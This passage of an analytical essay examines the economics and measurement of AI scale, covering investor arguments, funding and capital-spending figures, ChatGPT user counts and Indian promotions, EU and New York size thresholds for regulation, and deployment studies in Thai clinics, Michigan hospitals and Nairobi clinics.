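Progress in mathematics does little to weaken Diaz and Madaio's argument. *Bitter Economics* (Casado, 2025) relays the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy's view that AI suits problems that are hard to specify but possible to verify, with mathematics and code among the examples. A proof is correct for every community that reads it, but people have no comparable test for whether a letter is respectful or a rule about insults is fair. Progress in mathematics is therefore a poor guide to progress on those tasks.

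### Investors on scale

Martin Casado invests in technology companies for Andreessen Horowitz, a California venture capital firm. His essay takes its title from "The Bitter Lesson" (2019), in which the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that methods able to use more computation eventually beat clever ones. Casado concludes that an AI company with a small team can spend far more than a traditional software company could, by buying data and graphics chips. Traditional software companies could use only a limited amount of money, because adding programmers to a complicated project often slows it down, and he writes that too much funding usually harmed young companies.

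Casado concludes that Sutton's lesson is good for investors because it "allows steady and scalable deployment of capital". Here, "scalable" describes the investor's spending. The appeal has something in common with that of the plantation as Tsing describes it, though without the violence, because the investor can add more of a uniform input and expect the rest of the enterprise to stay the same.

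Casado moves quickly from Kaplan's formula, which relates computing power to loss, to the growth of companies. He says more powerful systems have brought "historic growth rates for both new users and revenue", but gives no figures. For the investment to make sense, he says, a company must have enough data and chips, and its product must be useful enough to recover the cost. He also admits that AI is often a very inefficient way to solve a problem, a view close to that of Varoquaux and colleagues. He therefore concludes that AI companies should go after "massive markets" that ordinary software serves poorly.

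His colleague Torenberg (2026), in *The Case for Scaling Venture*, applies the same reasoning to venture firms. He argues that leading companies now need enormous sums early on, citing the billions OpenAI must spend on chips, and that only very large funds can supply them. He was responding to Roelof Botha of Sequoia, who had said that only a fixed number of companies succeed each year and that too much money was available to invest in them. Torenberg replies that about 150 companies a year now reach $100 million in revenue, up from about 15 in the past, and that the biggest winners are far bigger than before.

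More successful companies don't guarantee good returns, because investors may pay too much for them. Torenberg responds that the top firms have continued to earn strong multiples and that some have returned more than ten times a $1 billion fund, but he doesn't name the firms or give their results. A larger fund also needs larger successes. To triple its money from a 10 percent stake in one company, a $10 billion fund needs that company to be worth $300 billion.

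Both essays also promote the firm's own business. At the usual fee of 2 percent, the managers of a $10 billion fund collect $200 million a year whether or not the fund makes a profit. Torenberg's essay is therefore better evidence of how investors justify large funds than of how well those funds perform, though his argument may still be right.

### Counting the money

Dominguez (2026) reports in *Global VC Hits $698B Through Q3* that venture investment worldwide reached $698 billion in the first three quarters of 2026, while the number of deals fell by 23 percent. The United States accounted for $515.8 billion, of which AI companies received 82.7 percent. The U.S. total was about five times what venture capitalists invested there in all of 2000, before adjusting for inflation.

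Estimates of AI's share of worldwide venture funding differ by source. For 2025, OECD (2026) figures put it at 61 percent, while Bain's *Global Venture Capital Outlook* (2026) puts it at just over a quarter. For the first quarter of 2026, Digital Applied's *AI Venture Funding 2026* (2026) cites an 80 percent estimate from the data company Crunchbase, and Fenwick's *AI as the Center of Gravity for VC* (2026) gives 61 percent, based on another dataset. International Business Times' *AI is Taking Almost Two Thirds of All Venture Funding* (2026) covers the third quarter.

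Different definitions probably account for much of the variation. An accounting program with a chatbot may count as AI in one database and as financial software in another. The share also jumps whenever a single laboratory raises a huge sum. By Crunchbase's count, four companies took $188 billion of the $300 billion invested in the first quarter. Most other AI startups found it much harder to raise money than that total suggests.

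The largest technology companies spend similar amounts of their own money. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) adds up their forecasts for capital spending, which covers long-lasting assets such as buildings and computers. For 2026, Amazon expected to spend $220 billion, Google $195 billion to $205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135 billion to $145 billion, for a total of $720 billion to $740 billion. In the third quarter alone, the four spent more than $210 billion, 84 percent more than a year earlier. Not all of this is for AI, since Amazon also builds warehouses.

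Adding Chinese companies and Oracle raises the total further. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports that the analyst firm TrendForce estimates capital spending by nine companies at $957 billion in 2026 and forecasts more than $1.5 trillion for 2027.

Adding these sums to the venture total would not show how much the world spends on AI, because the same dollar could be counted twice. For example, a laboratory may raise money from investors and pay it to a cloud company for computing power, and the cloud company may use it to build a data centre.

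In *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?*, Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) attribute the boom in data centres to a widespread belief that capability grows with model size. They point out that people who expect AI to cure diseases and people who fear it will destroy humanity tend to share this belief. The belief probably explains part of the construction, but companies also need data centres to run existing models for their current customers. Luccioni and LaCroix also report that governments in places including San Francisco, New York State and Thailand have temporarily halted construction amid concerns about energy, water and land.

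### From training costs to new users

Madaio and colleagues suggested that venture capital helps explain why AI systems spread to new places. For large models, the explanation would be that training costs force companies to raise money, investors then expect rapid growth in revenue and users, and companies look for those users in more and more countries.

The rise in training costs is well documented. The computation needed to train a model is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens, so a developer who follows Hoffmann and colleagues and makes both ten times larger needs about a hundred times as much computation. Cheaper chips offset only part of this increase. Funding totals and Torenberg's account of why laboratories need the money are also good evidence that the cost leads them to raise more.

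The sources describe investors' expectations only in general terms. Casado says that products must recover their costs, and he favours massive markets, which makes sense given the arithmetic of a venture fund. *Research as Resistance* (2025) treats generative AI as a case of blitzscaling, which depends more on investment than on revenue. That can be true even if revenue is growing as fast as Casado says, since costs may grow faster. Neither source records what an investor asked of a particular AI company or how the company responded.

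The claim that investors' expectations led companies to expand into new countries is therefore an inference. Even a company that paid for training out of its own profits would want to expand, because training is a fixed cost that it can spread over more users. Evidence that venture capital made a difference would have to come from board papers, investment contracts, or a comparison of companies with similar models but different sources of money.

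Such a comparison may be possible, because much of the money doesn't come from venture capitalists. Google and Meta pay for much of their AI spending with advertising income. Large companies have also invested directly in laboratories, as Microsoft did in OpenAI and Amazon in Anthropic, and they may want cloud customers as much as a rise in the value of their shares. According to EconoTimes' *Five Cloud Firms’ Capital-Spending Index Nears 6,800 From Its 2011 Base* (2026), capital spending at five of the largest firms has risen faster than their free cash flow, the money left over after expenses and investment, and technology companies have sold bonds to help fund data centres.

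Unlike a venture capitalist, a bondholder has little reason to encourage a gamble on enormous growth, because she receives only the agreed interest even if the borrower becomes sixty times as valuable. But she needs the company to earn enough to make its payments, and an idle data centre earns nothing. Debt can therefore also push a company to find more users, although a steady customer at home helps cover the payments as well as a new one abroad does.

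## The worldwide release of AI products and the counting of users, 2022 to 2026

AI companies have looked for users abroad from the start. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, as a free website that people in most countries could open the same day. It had more than 100 million users within months. The text prediction manager in the study by Madaio and colleagues had described releasing a product one tier of languages at a time. But a chatbot trained on text from much of the web can already write in dozens of languages, some of them badly, so its maker can offer it in all of them at once.

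Some companies still released their chatbots in stages, often for legal reasons. OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT from Italy for about four weeks in the spring of 2023, after the country's data protection authority objected to how it handled personal data. Google opened its chatbot, then called Bard, to the United States and Britain in March 2023 and to about 180 countries and territories in May. The European Union had to wait until July. Anthropic's Claude reached the EU in May 2024, ten months after its American release. If companies had ordered their releases by expected revenue, the EU would have been among the first markets, so privacy law probably explains much of the delay.

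OpenAI reported 900 million weekly users in February 2026 and more than a billion at the end of July. The company had meant to reach a billion by the end of 2025, according to Hess's *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users as AI rivalry* (2026). On November 2, Adam Fry, who runs OpenAI's consumer products, put the figure at 1.2 billion, according to IT之家's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026).

### Free subscriptions in India

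People in India download more generative AI apps than people in any other country, but few pay for them. From July 2025, three American companies tried giving away their paid versions there.

| Company | What it gave away | Usual price | First free periods end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, with Airtel | 12 months of Perplexity Pro | about $200 a year | July 2026 |
| OpenAI | 12 months of ChatGPT Go | ₹399 a month | November 2026 |
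| Google, with Jio | 18 months of Google AI Pro | ₹35,100 for 18 months | April 2027 |

Perplexity, whose product answers questions by searching the web, offered free subscriptions to all 360 million customers of Airtel, India's second-largest mobile operator. At the usual price, these subscriptions would have cost $72 billion, roughly four times investors' valuation of the company at the time. Perplexity could afford the offer because most people who can claim a free subscription never do, and an unused subscription costs almost nothing to provide. Subscriptions that are used do cost money, because a chatbot, unlike a copy of a payroll program, needs computing power for every answer.

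Google partnered with Jio, Airtel's larger rival. OpenAI made its offer without a telecom operator, giving a free year of ChatGPT Go to anyone in India who signed up from November 4, 2025. It had introduced ChatGPT Go, a cheap subscription, in India that August. *OpenAI, Google, Microsoft* (Bordoloi, 2025) describes India as a key market in the race for the next billion AI users.

The operators got something to advertise that their competitors lacked. Jio limited its offer to customers on unlimited 5G plans, which gave people on cheaper plans a reason to upgrade. It is hard to say how many upgraded because of the offer, since Indians were moving to 5G anyway. The AI companies got users, some of whom might later pay, and many conversations that could help them improve their products for India.

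By December 2026, only Perplexity's offer had ended early enough to show results. *Perplexity印度免费AI一年后收入不降反升60%* (中财网, 2026) reports them, based partly on estimates from the app analytics firm Sensor Tower.

| What one counts | Number |
|---|---|
| Monthly users before the offer | 2.6 million |
| Airtel customers who could claim it | 360 million |
| Downloads during the seven months it was open | 56 million |
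| Monthly users at the peak | 22 million |
| Monthly users in July 2026 | 14 million |

Perplexity could honestly announce any of these numbers, but they give different impressions of its success. Its monthly users in India rose more than fivefold, but even if all 14 million were Airtel customers, they would be only 4 percent of the people offered the $200 product for free. Downloads fell by more than 90 percent after Perplexity stopped accepting new claims for the free offer in January 2026.

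Revenue from the app in India then rose by about 60 percent. 中财网 takes this as an early sign that people who get used to a good free service will pay for it, but the dates don't fit that explanation well. The first free years began in July 2025, so none ended before July 2026. If the 60 percent covers the months since January, as it seems to, most of the extra money probably came from people who had arrived too late to get the app for free. Daily revenue in the second half of July, when the first free years were ending, is better evidence because it was still higher than during the last part of the promotion, though nobody could separate the people who had decided to pay from those who had forgotten to cancel.

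The same problem will affect OpenAI's results. Business Today's *ChatGPT Go, Gemini Pro, Perplexity Pro* (2026) warns readers that ChatGPT Go renews at ₹399 a month, between $4 and $5, unless they cancel. In August, some subscribers who tried to cancel were reportedly offered three months at ₹99 a month. Kanchwala's *ChatGPT Go India Users Get Three Months For Just ₹99* says the offer could appear after a user complained about the price and named Google's Gemini as the alternative.

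OpenAI also plans to earn money from people who won't pay by showing them advertisements. In August 2026 it announced that it would show advertisements in India to adults on the free version and on Go, a paid version, according to Prokerala's *ChatGPT to run ads in India for users of Free, Go tiers*. Subscribers to the more expensive versions won't see them. The company was preparing to list its shares at the time.

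### Governments as partners, and uneven use

OpenAI has also looked for users through governments. In May 2025 it announced a programme called OpenAI for Countries. Through it, the company offers to help governments build data centres and adapt ChatGPT for their citizens, while partner countries invest in OpenAI's infrastructure. The first agreement was for a data centre complex in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of one gigawatt, about the output of a nuclear reactor. A few months earlier, OpenAI had agreed with Estonia to provide a version of ChatGPT for secondary schools, starting with about 20,000 pupils. A count of partner countries would not show how different these agreements are.

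The ranking of countries by AI use also changes with the unit. In figures Anthropic published in September 2025, India had the second-largest share of Claude use, at 7.2 percent, behind the United States at 21.6 percent. But use per working-age person in India was only about a quarter of the world average, while in Israel it was seven times the average. Microsoft estimated the share of people in each country who used any AI product in the second half of 2025, and put the United Arab Emirates first, at 64 percent. The United States came 24th, at 28 percent.

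Both sets of figures predate most of the growth in 2026, and Anthropic's covers only one product. They still show why a company planning where to expand should decide what it wants to know before it looks at a ranking. India has an enormous number of AI users, but most people there don't use AI, which a company might read as either an opportunity or a warning.

### What 1.2 billion weekly users means

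OpenAI's figure of 1.2 billion is a count of accounts and devices, which is close to but somewhat higher than the number of people. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, several of whom worked at OpenAI, explain this in *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025). Someone with two email addresses can have two accounts, and someone who uses ChatGPT without logging in on a phone and a laptop may be counted twice. Families who share an account lower the total, but the researchers expected double counting to have the larger effect.

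The figure also doesn't measure how much each person uses the product. In July 2025, ChatGPT's roughly 700 million weekly users sent 18 billion messages a week, an average of about 26 each. Someone who asked one question about a recipe counted as one user, as did a programmer who used it all day.

The number of users also depends on the period over which they are counted. If a million people use an assistant every week and another million use it once a month, it has about 1.25 million users in a typical week but 2 million over a month. OpenAI publishes weekly figures for ChatGPT, whereas Google publishes monthly ones for Gemini, which had 750 million users at the end of 2025. Since a monthly count can't be lower than a weekly count of the same people, ChatGPT's lead was larger than the difference between the two published figures.

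Growth rates need similar care. Fry said ChatGPT had added 200 million weekly users in two months, which implies it had about a billion in early September. But OpenAI had already announced more than a billion on July 31. Growth may have nearly stopped in August, when many students are on holiday, or rounding may hide some of the growth. In early December, the company still said "more than 1.2 billion".

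It also said in December that more than 100 million of these users, about one in twelve, were paying, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. In February it had reported more than 50 million individual subscribers and more than 9 million paying business users. The number of paying users has therefore grown by about 70 percent if the December figure includes businesses, and doubled if it doesn't. The first free years in India ended in November, so some of the new paying users may be Indians who haven't yet noticed the charge.

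Journalists often compare ChatGPT's growth with Facebook's. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) says that Facebook took six years to reach a billion users, but The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* says eight and a half. Both could be right, because Facebook opened to Harvard students in February 2004 and to the general public in September 2006, and announced its billionth user in October 2012. Facebook counted monthly users, so comparing weekly users would make ChatGPT look faster still. But Facebook's billion users were about two-fifths of the roughly 2.4 billion people online in 2012, while ChatGPT's 1.2 billion are about a fifth of the roughly 6 billion online now.

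A count of countries is less informative than any of these measures. A company can correctly say that its assistant is available in 180 countries as soon as its website accepts visitors from them, even if the assistant is nearly useless in the main language of 30 of them. To count the countries where the assistant works well, the company would have to test it in each one, which is slow and might produce a smaller number.

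Companies often report annualised revenue, which is usually one month's revenue multiplied by twelve. OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $20 billion at the end of 2025, but according to press reports it took in only about $13 billion over the year. The higher figure fairly describes a fast-growing company only if it keeps its customers. Suppose that 2 million Indians pay ₹399 for ChatGPT Go in the first month after their free year. That month's revenue is ₹798 million, or about ₹9.6 billion annualised. If half of them notice the charge and cancel, and the rest stay for the whole year, OpenAI will receive about ₹5.2 billion.

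### Who counts as a user in European law

A company's user count can determine its legal obligations under the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online services. A poorly defined count therefore matters more under the act than it does to investors and journalists, for whom it is mostly a nuisance. The strictest part of the act applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly "active recipients" in the EU, about a tenth of its population. Article 33, which Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces, requires the European Commission to adjust the threshold if the population changes by 5 percent or more. A service that meets this threshold must assess and reduce the risks it creates for things like elections and children's wellbeing, and pay for independent audits.

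The European Commission's *Questions and Answers on identification and counting of active recipients* (2023) explains whom companies should count as users under the Digital Services Act. For an online shop that hosts other sellers, a user is anyone who sees the listings, whether or not they buy something or log in. The sellers count too. For a search engine, a user is anyone who submits a query and sees the results. Companies should avoid counting people twice where they can, but the act doesn't allow them to track people to do so. They may leave out bots if they can identify them. These rules protect privacy but make the totals less accurate, and somewhat larger than the number of people.

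Zalando, a German online fashion shop, had more than 83 million monthly visitors from the EU. It sells its own stock alongside goods from outside sellers, and the act treats only the outside sellers' part as a platform. Zalando therefore argued that it should count only the users of that part. It estimated their number from the outside sellers' share of the value of sales at about 30 million, well below the threshold, but the Commission counted all the visitors.

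In September 2025 the General Court, the EU's second-highest court, sided with the Commission against Zalando. According to the court's *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal* (2025), Zalando could not say which of its visitors had seen outside sellers' products, so the Commission could treat all of them as having seen some. When Zalando and an outside seller offered the same shoe, it appeared on a single page, and customers learned who was selling it only after choosing a size.

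Zalando's estimate implies that outside sellers made about 37 percent of sales. If they also had 37 percent of the listings, and each visitor saw a random selection, rough arithmetic supports the court's result.

| Products each visitor looks at | Visitors who see at least one from an outside seller |
|---|---|
| 1 | 31 million |
| 2 | 50 million |
| 5 | 75 million |
| 10 | 82 million |

Zalando's figure would be right if each visitor looked at only one product. If each looked at two, the shop would be over the threshold. Real visitors don't see random selections, and someone who looks at only one brand might never come across an outside seller. But a visitor can see a dangerous or fake product without buying anything, so sales are a poor guide to how many people were exposed to one.

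Zalando had a better argument about consistency. Its chief executive, Robert Gentz, complained that the Commission had judged Zalando by its visitors and other companies by their users, according to Pinsent Masons. The act lets the Commission set a common method of counting, but it hadn't done so by the time of the judgment. The law firm A&L Goodbody's *Zalando v Commission* (2025) notes that companies' figures are therefore not always comparable. The court thought that this left each company responsible for finding a reliable method, and that any others that undercounted were themselves at fault.

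A week later, the same court annulled the fees that the Commission had charged Meta and TikTok for supervising them. The fees depended on user numbers, and the court annulled them because the Commission had set out its method for counting users in the wrong kind of legal document. The court kept the fees in effect for up to a year so that the Commission could correct this.

Zalando appealed to the EU's highest court on November 13, 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Zalando filed appeal before Court of Justice of the European Union*. Brandstätter (2025) reports that Zalando would contest a "severely flawed definition" of users. Amazon also lost a separate case, *Amazon EU Sarl v Commission* (2025). It had itself reported more than 45 million users, so it challenged the rules instead of the count.

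### ChatGPT becomes a search engine

The same act requires OpenAI to publish a user count, but only for ChatGPT's web search feature. The latest figure comes from OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, and earlier ones come from press reports, including The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU*.

| Six months ending | Average monthly users of ChatGPT search in the EU |
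|---|---|
| October 2024 | 11.2 million |
| March 2025 | 41.3 million |
| September 2025 | 120.4 million |
| March 2026 | 159.1 million |
| September 2026 | 185.6 million |

Some of the growth in search users comes from people who already used ChatGPT. OpenAI opened the search feature to everyone, including people without accounts, in February 2025. ChatGPT also runs searches automatically for some questions, even when the user hasn't asked for one. A person who has only asked for poems becomes a search user on asking who won an election. If engineers adjusted the software to search more often, the number of search users would rise even if nobody new joined. In the spring of 2025, when the count was just under 45 million, such a change could have pushed it past that number. A similar adjustment could hardly bring it back under 45 million now, because the count would have to fall by three-quarters.

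ChatGPT's user count passed the Digital Services Act's threshold in figures that OpenAI published in October 2025, but the European Commission took ten months to designate the service. Agence Europe's *With its 120 million monthly users, ChatGPT could be included in platforms* explained that the count wasn't enough, because it was unclear whether ChatGPT was a kind of service that the act covers. A Commission spokesman said that language models could fall under the act but had to be judged case by case. The Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on August 31, 2026. The Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* states that the service has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* puts the number of services in the strictest category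 at 28.

It isn't yet clear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. In *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note that most people use ChatGPT for conversations that may involve no search. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and doesn't seem to have separated its functions. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess. If the Commission agrees, a designation based on the number of search users will also apply rules to conversations that involve no search. Unlike Zalando, OpenAI can distinguish users who search from those who don't, so it can report the smaller group.

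OpenAI says that nobody should use the published average for any purpose other than the act. This is sensible, because dividing 185.6 million by 1.2 billion would suggest that the EU has about 15 percent of ChatGPT's users, but the first number covers one feature over a month, while the second covers the whole product over a week.

### Thresholds in computing power and revenue

Other laws on AI use different measures of size. The EU's AI Act has extra rules for general-purpose models that pose what it calls systemic risk. It presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations (single additions or multiplications). Engineers estimate the number of operations by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of training tokens, then by six. Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, took about 6 × 10^23 operations, or about a seventeenth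 of the threshold.

The AI Act's threshold for training computation doesn't take the number of users into account. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot was the most downloaded free app in many countries. The model behind it used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. However, the Act lets the Commission add a model below the threshold for other reasons, including the number of users.

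New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. It defines a large developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million. The version that legislators first passed would have covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train models. That version could have covered a laboratory with billions from investors and nothing to sell, which the final version exempts until its revenue passes the threshold.

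Three invented companies show how differently the laws sort them.

| Company | Strictest tier of the Digital Services Act | Systemic-risk rules of the AI Act | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free chatbot with web search and a small model, 60 million monthly users in the EU | Yes | No | No |
| New laboratory selling a huge model to a few European firms for $50 million a year | No | Yes | No |
| Developer selling a huge model only to American firms, for $1 billion a year | No | No | Yes |

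Each measure suits a different concern. The number of users matters most when the concern is bad information reaching many people. Computing power is a rough guide to what a model can do, and regulators can check it before anyone has used the model, but it becomes a worse guide as developers learn to build equally capable models with less of it. Revenue mainly indicates whether a company can afford to comply. It is a poor guide to danger, because the same model is as dangerous in a small laboratory as in a large one.

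### McKenna and Hartzog on scale in law

All of these thresholds imply that bigger things need stricter rules. McKenna and Hartzog distinguish cases where "scale is more" from cases where "scale is different", and think lawmakers usually have only the first in mind. Under American negligence law, for example, courts sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the probability of an accident multiplied by the harm it would do. A larger activity causes more harm in total, which can justify a more expensive precaution, but the method stays the same.

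*Taking Scale Seriously in Robotics and A.I. Law* (McKenna and Hartzog, 2023), an early draft, describes four ways in which growth can change the problem itself. It can affect different people, as when a company uses some customers' data to draw conclusions about others who never gave it any. It can create new problems, as when a few hundred delivery robots make a pavement unusable, though one would be only a curiosity. It can show that an old assumption was wrong, for instance that a slightly misleading website design does too little harm to matter. And it can defeat a remedy that used to work. A person can sue over one false statement, but lawsuits are nearly useless against a program that produces thousands an hour.

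They add that paying attention to scale isn't necessarily an argument for more regulation. Once an unusual practice becomes normal, people may learn to protect themselves from it, and each instance may do less harm.

The EU's threshold of 45 million users arguably has little to do with changes of this kind, since nothing in particular happens to a platform when its 45 millionth user arrives. The General Court accepted the threshold because a marketplace of that size can expose a significant part of the population to dangerous products. A fixed number is also practical, because a company can see it coming and a regulator with a limited staff can concentrate on 28 services instead of thousands.

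A threshold based on a fixed number of users can miss harms that depend on something else. McKenna and Hartzog mention that biased hiring software could shut people out of whole careers. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten employers dominate an occupation, a million qualified people apply to all of them, and each employer wrongly rejects 10 percent. If the employers make their mistakes independently, each applicant has a one in ten billion chance of being rejected by all ten. If they all use the same program and it makes the same mistakes each time, 100,000 people can't get a job in the occupation at all. The number of wrongful rejections is a million in both cases. A regulator who counted the software company's customers would find only ten, but one who measured the share of jobs that depended on its program would get 100 percent.

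## AI systems moved, adapted or built locally, 2020 to 2026

The number of users shows how widely an AI system has spread, but not how well it works in each new setting. The portability trap described by Selbst and colleagues implies that a system moved unchanged into a new setting will often mislead or harm people. Studies since 2020 of several systems in clinics, hospitals and cities allow a comparison of that prediction with what happened.

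Hardly any AI system moves to a new setting completely unchanged. A company may keep its model but rewrite the model's instructions, or keep both and change who acts on the results. Saying that a system failed because nobody adapted it therefore explains little unless we know which part stayed the same.

### An eye test in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina so gradually that people notice only once they are losing their sight. Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and about 200 retina specialists. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to specialists, who might take weeks to reply. Google trained a program to read the photographs in minutes. Before any clinic used it, researchers tested it on 25,326 images from Thailand's screening programme and it passed, though the test included only images clear enough to grade.

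*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) examines what happened when nurses started using Google's AI to screen for diabetic blindness. The researchers regularly visited 11 clinics over eight months to watch and interview nurses, who often had to screen dozens of patients quickly in poor light. According to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*, the program rejected more than a fifth of the images, and each image took 60 to 90 seconds to upload. At that speed, uploading two photographs each for 100 patients would take between three and five hours.

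Rejecting a blurred image instead of guessing was reasonable for the program. The harm came from the study's rules, which automatically referred anyone with an unreadable image to an eye specialist. For someone with healthy eyes, that could mean a long journey and a lost day's pay. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, reports that the researchers changed this rule so that eye specialists reviewed the rejected images alongside patients' medical records before deciding who needed to travel.

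The program itself read retinas well. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) reports results for 7,651 patients at nine Thai clinics. The program caught 91.4 percent of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8 percent for regional specialists who read the same images. The two were equally good at clearing patients who didn't have the disease. Google partly funded the study, which ran from December 2018 to March 2020. It overlapped with the fieldwork, so it can't show whether the new referral rule solved the clinics' problems.

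The medical part of the system therefore moved to Thailand without much trouble. The difficulties came from the lighting, the internet connections and a rule about referrals, none of which could have been discovered by testing on stored images. Regulators weren't looking for such problems either. MIT Technology Review's *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* points out that American and European rules for approving medical AI focused on accuracy and didn't explicitly require it to improve patients' health.

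### A sepsis alarm in Michigan

In sepsis, the body damages its own organs in response to an infection, and patients need treatment quickly. Epic, which supplies medical records software to many American hospitals, also offered them a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis. Epic had developed the model with data from about 405,000 patient encounters in three health systems.

Andrew Wong and colleagues tested a proprietary sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021). Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of these stays. At the hospital's chosen threshold, the model flagged 6,971 stays, but only 843 of them involved sepsis. It missed two-thirds of the cases, and about seven in eight flagged stays were false alarms.

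Those figures depend on the threshold, so the researchers also measured how well the model ranked patients. Given a random patient with sepsis and a random patient without it, the model gave the patient with sepsis a higher score 63 percent of the time. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time, and Epic had reported between 76 and 83 percent.

The researchers in Michigan also defined sepsis differently, so the move from three health systems to a fourth may not explain the whole drop. One of the model's inputs was whether a doctor had already ordered antibiotics, which is a good sign of sepsis but comes too late to be useful. A test that counted such predictions as successes would have overstated the model's performance in any hospital. Epic objected that the study had ignored the tuning hospitals need to do before they use the model. If so, the product depended on work by each customer.

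In 2023, Patrick Lyons and colleagues provided better evidence about the effect of place by testing the model in nine hospitals in one network. The measure that was 63 percent at Michigan ranged from 55 to 73 percent across these hospitals. They shared an owner and a country, so a company that equated context with nationality would not have expected this variation.

In 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic had revised the single sepsis model it had sold to hundreds of hospitals. Epic changed its definition of when sepsis begins and advised each hospital to train its own version of the model on its own patients' data before using it.

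### The same questions in other languages

With language models, a researcher can run an unusually clean test by keeping the model the same and changing only the language. OpenAI has published its models' scores on a general-knowledge exam that professional translators put into 14 languages. GPT-4o, released in 2024, answered about 84 percent of the questions correctly in Spanish and 62 percent in Yoruba, which tens of millions of people speak, mainly in Nigeria. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored about 91 percent in Spanish and 81 percent in Yoruba.

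The gap shrank from about 22 points to 10, but both models made more than twice as many mistakes in Yoruba as in Spanish. The 81 percent is useful for judging whether Yoruba speakers now have a useful product, but the ratio of mistakes is more useful for judging whether they are getting the same product as Spanish speakers.

Harder exams show larger gaps between languages. *MMLU-ProX* (2025) put the same 11,829 questions to 36 models in 29 languages and found score differences of up to 24.3 points between languages with plenty of text and those with little. Developers have since replaced those models, so the current gaps may be smaller.

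A translated exam also doesn't test some of what people want from a model. In *Global MMLU* (2025), Shivalika Singh and colleagues found that 28 percent of the questions in a widely used exam required culturally specific knowledge. Of the questions that required geographical knowledge, about 85 percent concerned North America or Europe. A model can score well on a Yoruba translation of such an exam and still answer questions about Nigerian law or schools poorly.

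Still, the improvement in Yoruba counts against a strong version of the portability trap. OpenAI built a better general model rather than a separate one for Nigeria, and Yoruba speakers gained more from it than Spanish speakers did.

### An assistant for clinicians in Nairobi

Clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a supervised year, provide most primary care in Kenya. Penda Health, a company with 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, employs more than 100 of them. Its AI Consult tool sends an officer's notes to GPT-4o during a visit and returns a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal interrupts the officer, who must acknowledge it but may ignore the advice.

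*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda adapted the tool. Penda didn't change the model, but added a summary of Kenyan clinical guidelines and facts about its own clinics to the model's instructions. Staff also adjusted which problems were serious enough for a red signal. Missing vital signs were, but an incomplete medical history often wasn't, because flagging it would have required officers to change their note-taking too much. After officers complained, Penda stopped the tool from recommending tests that its clinics couldn't perform.

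The timing of the check mattered as much as its content. Penda first planned to run it when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, the officer had often explained the treatment and found it awkward to take back. Penda moved the check to when the officer finished a section of the notes, then rewrote the code to return an answer in under three seconds on average.

Even so, many officers ignored the warnings at first. They left a red signal unresolved in 35 to 40 percent of visits, about the same rate as officers whose software recorded the signals but didn't display them. Penda then appointed respected colleagues to coach them and told each officer how they compared with the others. Their rate fell to 20 percent, but it stayed at 40 percent among officers who couldn't see the signals.

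Penda randomly gave the tool to half the officers in each of 15 clinics, and the study covered 39,849 visits. Physicians who didn't know which officers had the tool rated the notes from a random sample of visits. The table covers the period after coaching began. Its error rates are calculated from the reductions that Korom and colleagues report and the number of visits needed to avert one error.

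| Type of error | Visits without the tool | Visits with the tool | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Ordering tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

In the first month, before the coaching, treatment errors fell by only 4 percent, which could have been chance. This suggests installing the tool wasn't enough. But Penda was still repairing the software that month, and officers were still getting used to it, so the coaching may not explain all of the later improvement.

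OpenAI paid for the study, and several of its employees helped write it. The physicians also judged only the notes, and a tool that prompts people to write more could improve the notes without improving anyone's health. In follow-up calls eight days later, 3.8 percent of patients whose officers had the tool said they were no better, compared with 4.3 percent of the others, a difference too small to rule out chance.

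*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial that followed patients at Penda's 16 clinics for two weeks. Treatment failed for 2.2 percent of patients whose officers had the tool and 2.0 percent of those whose officers didn't. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the tool, but the plausible range was from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher.

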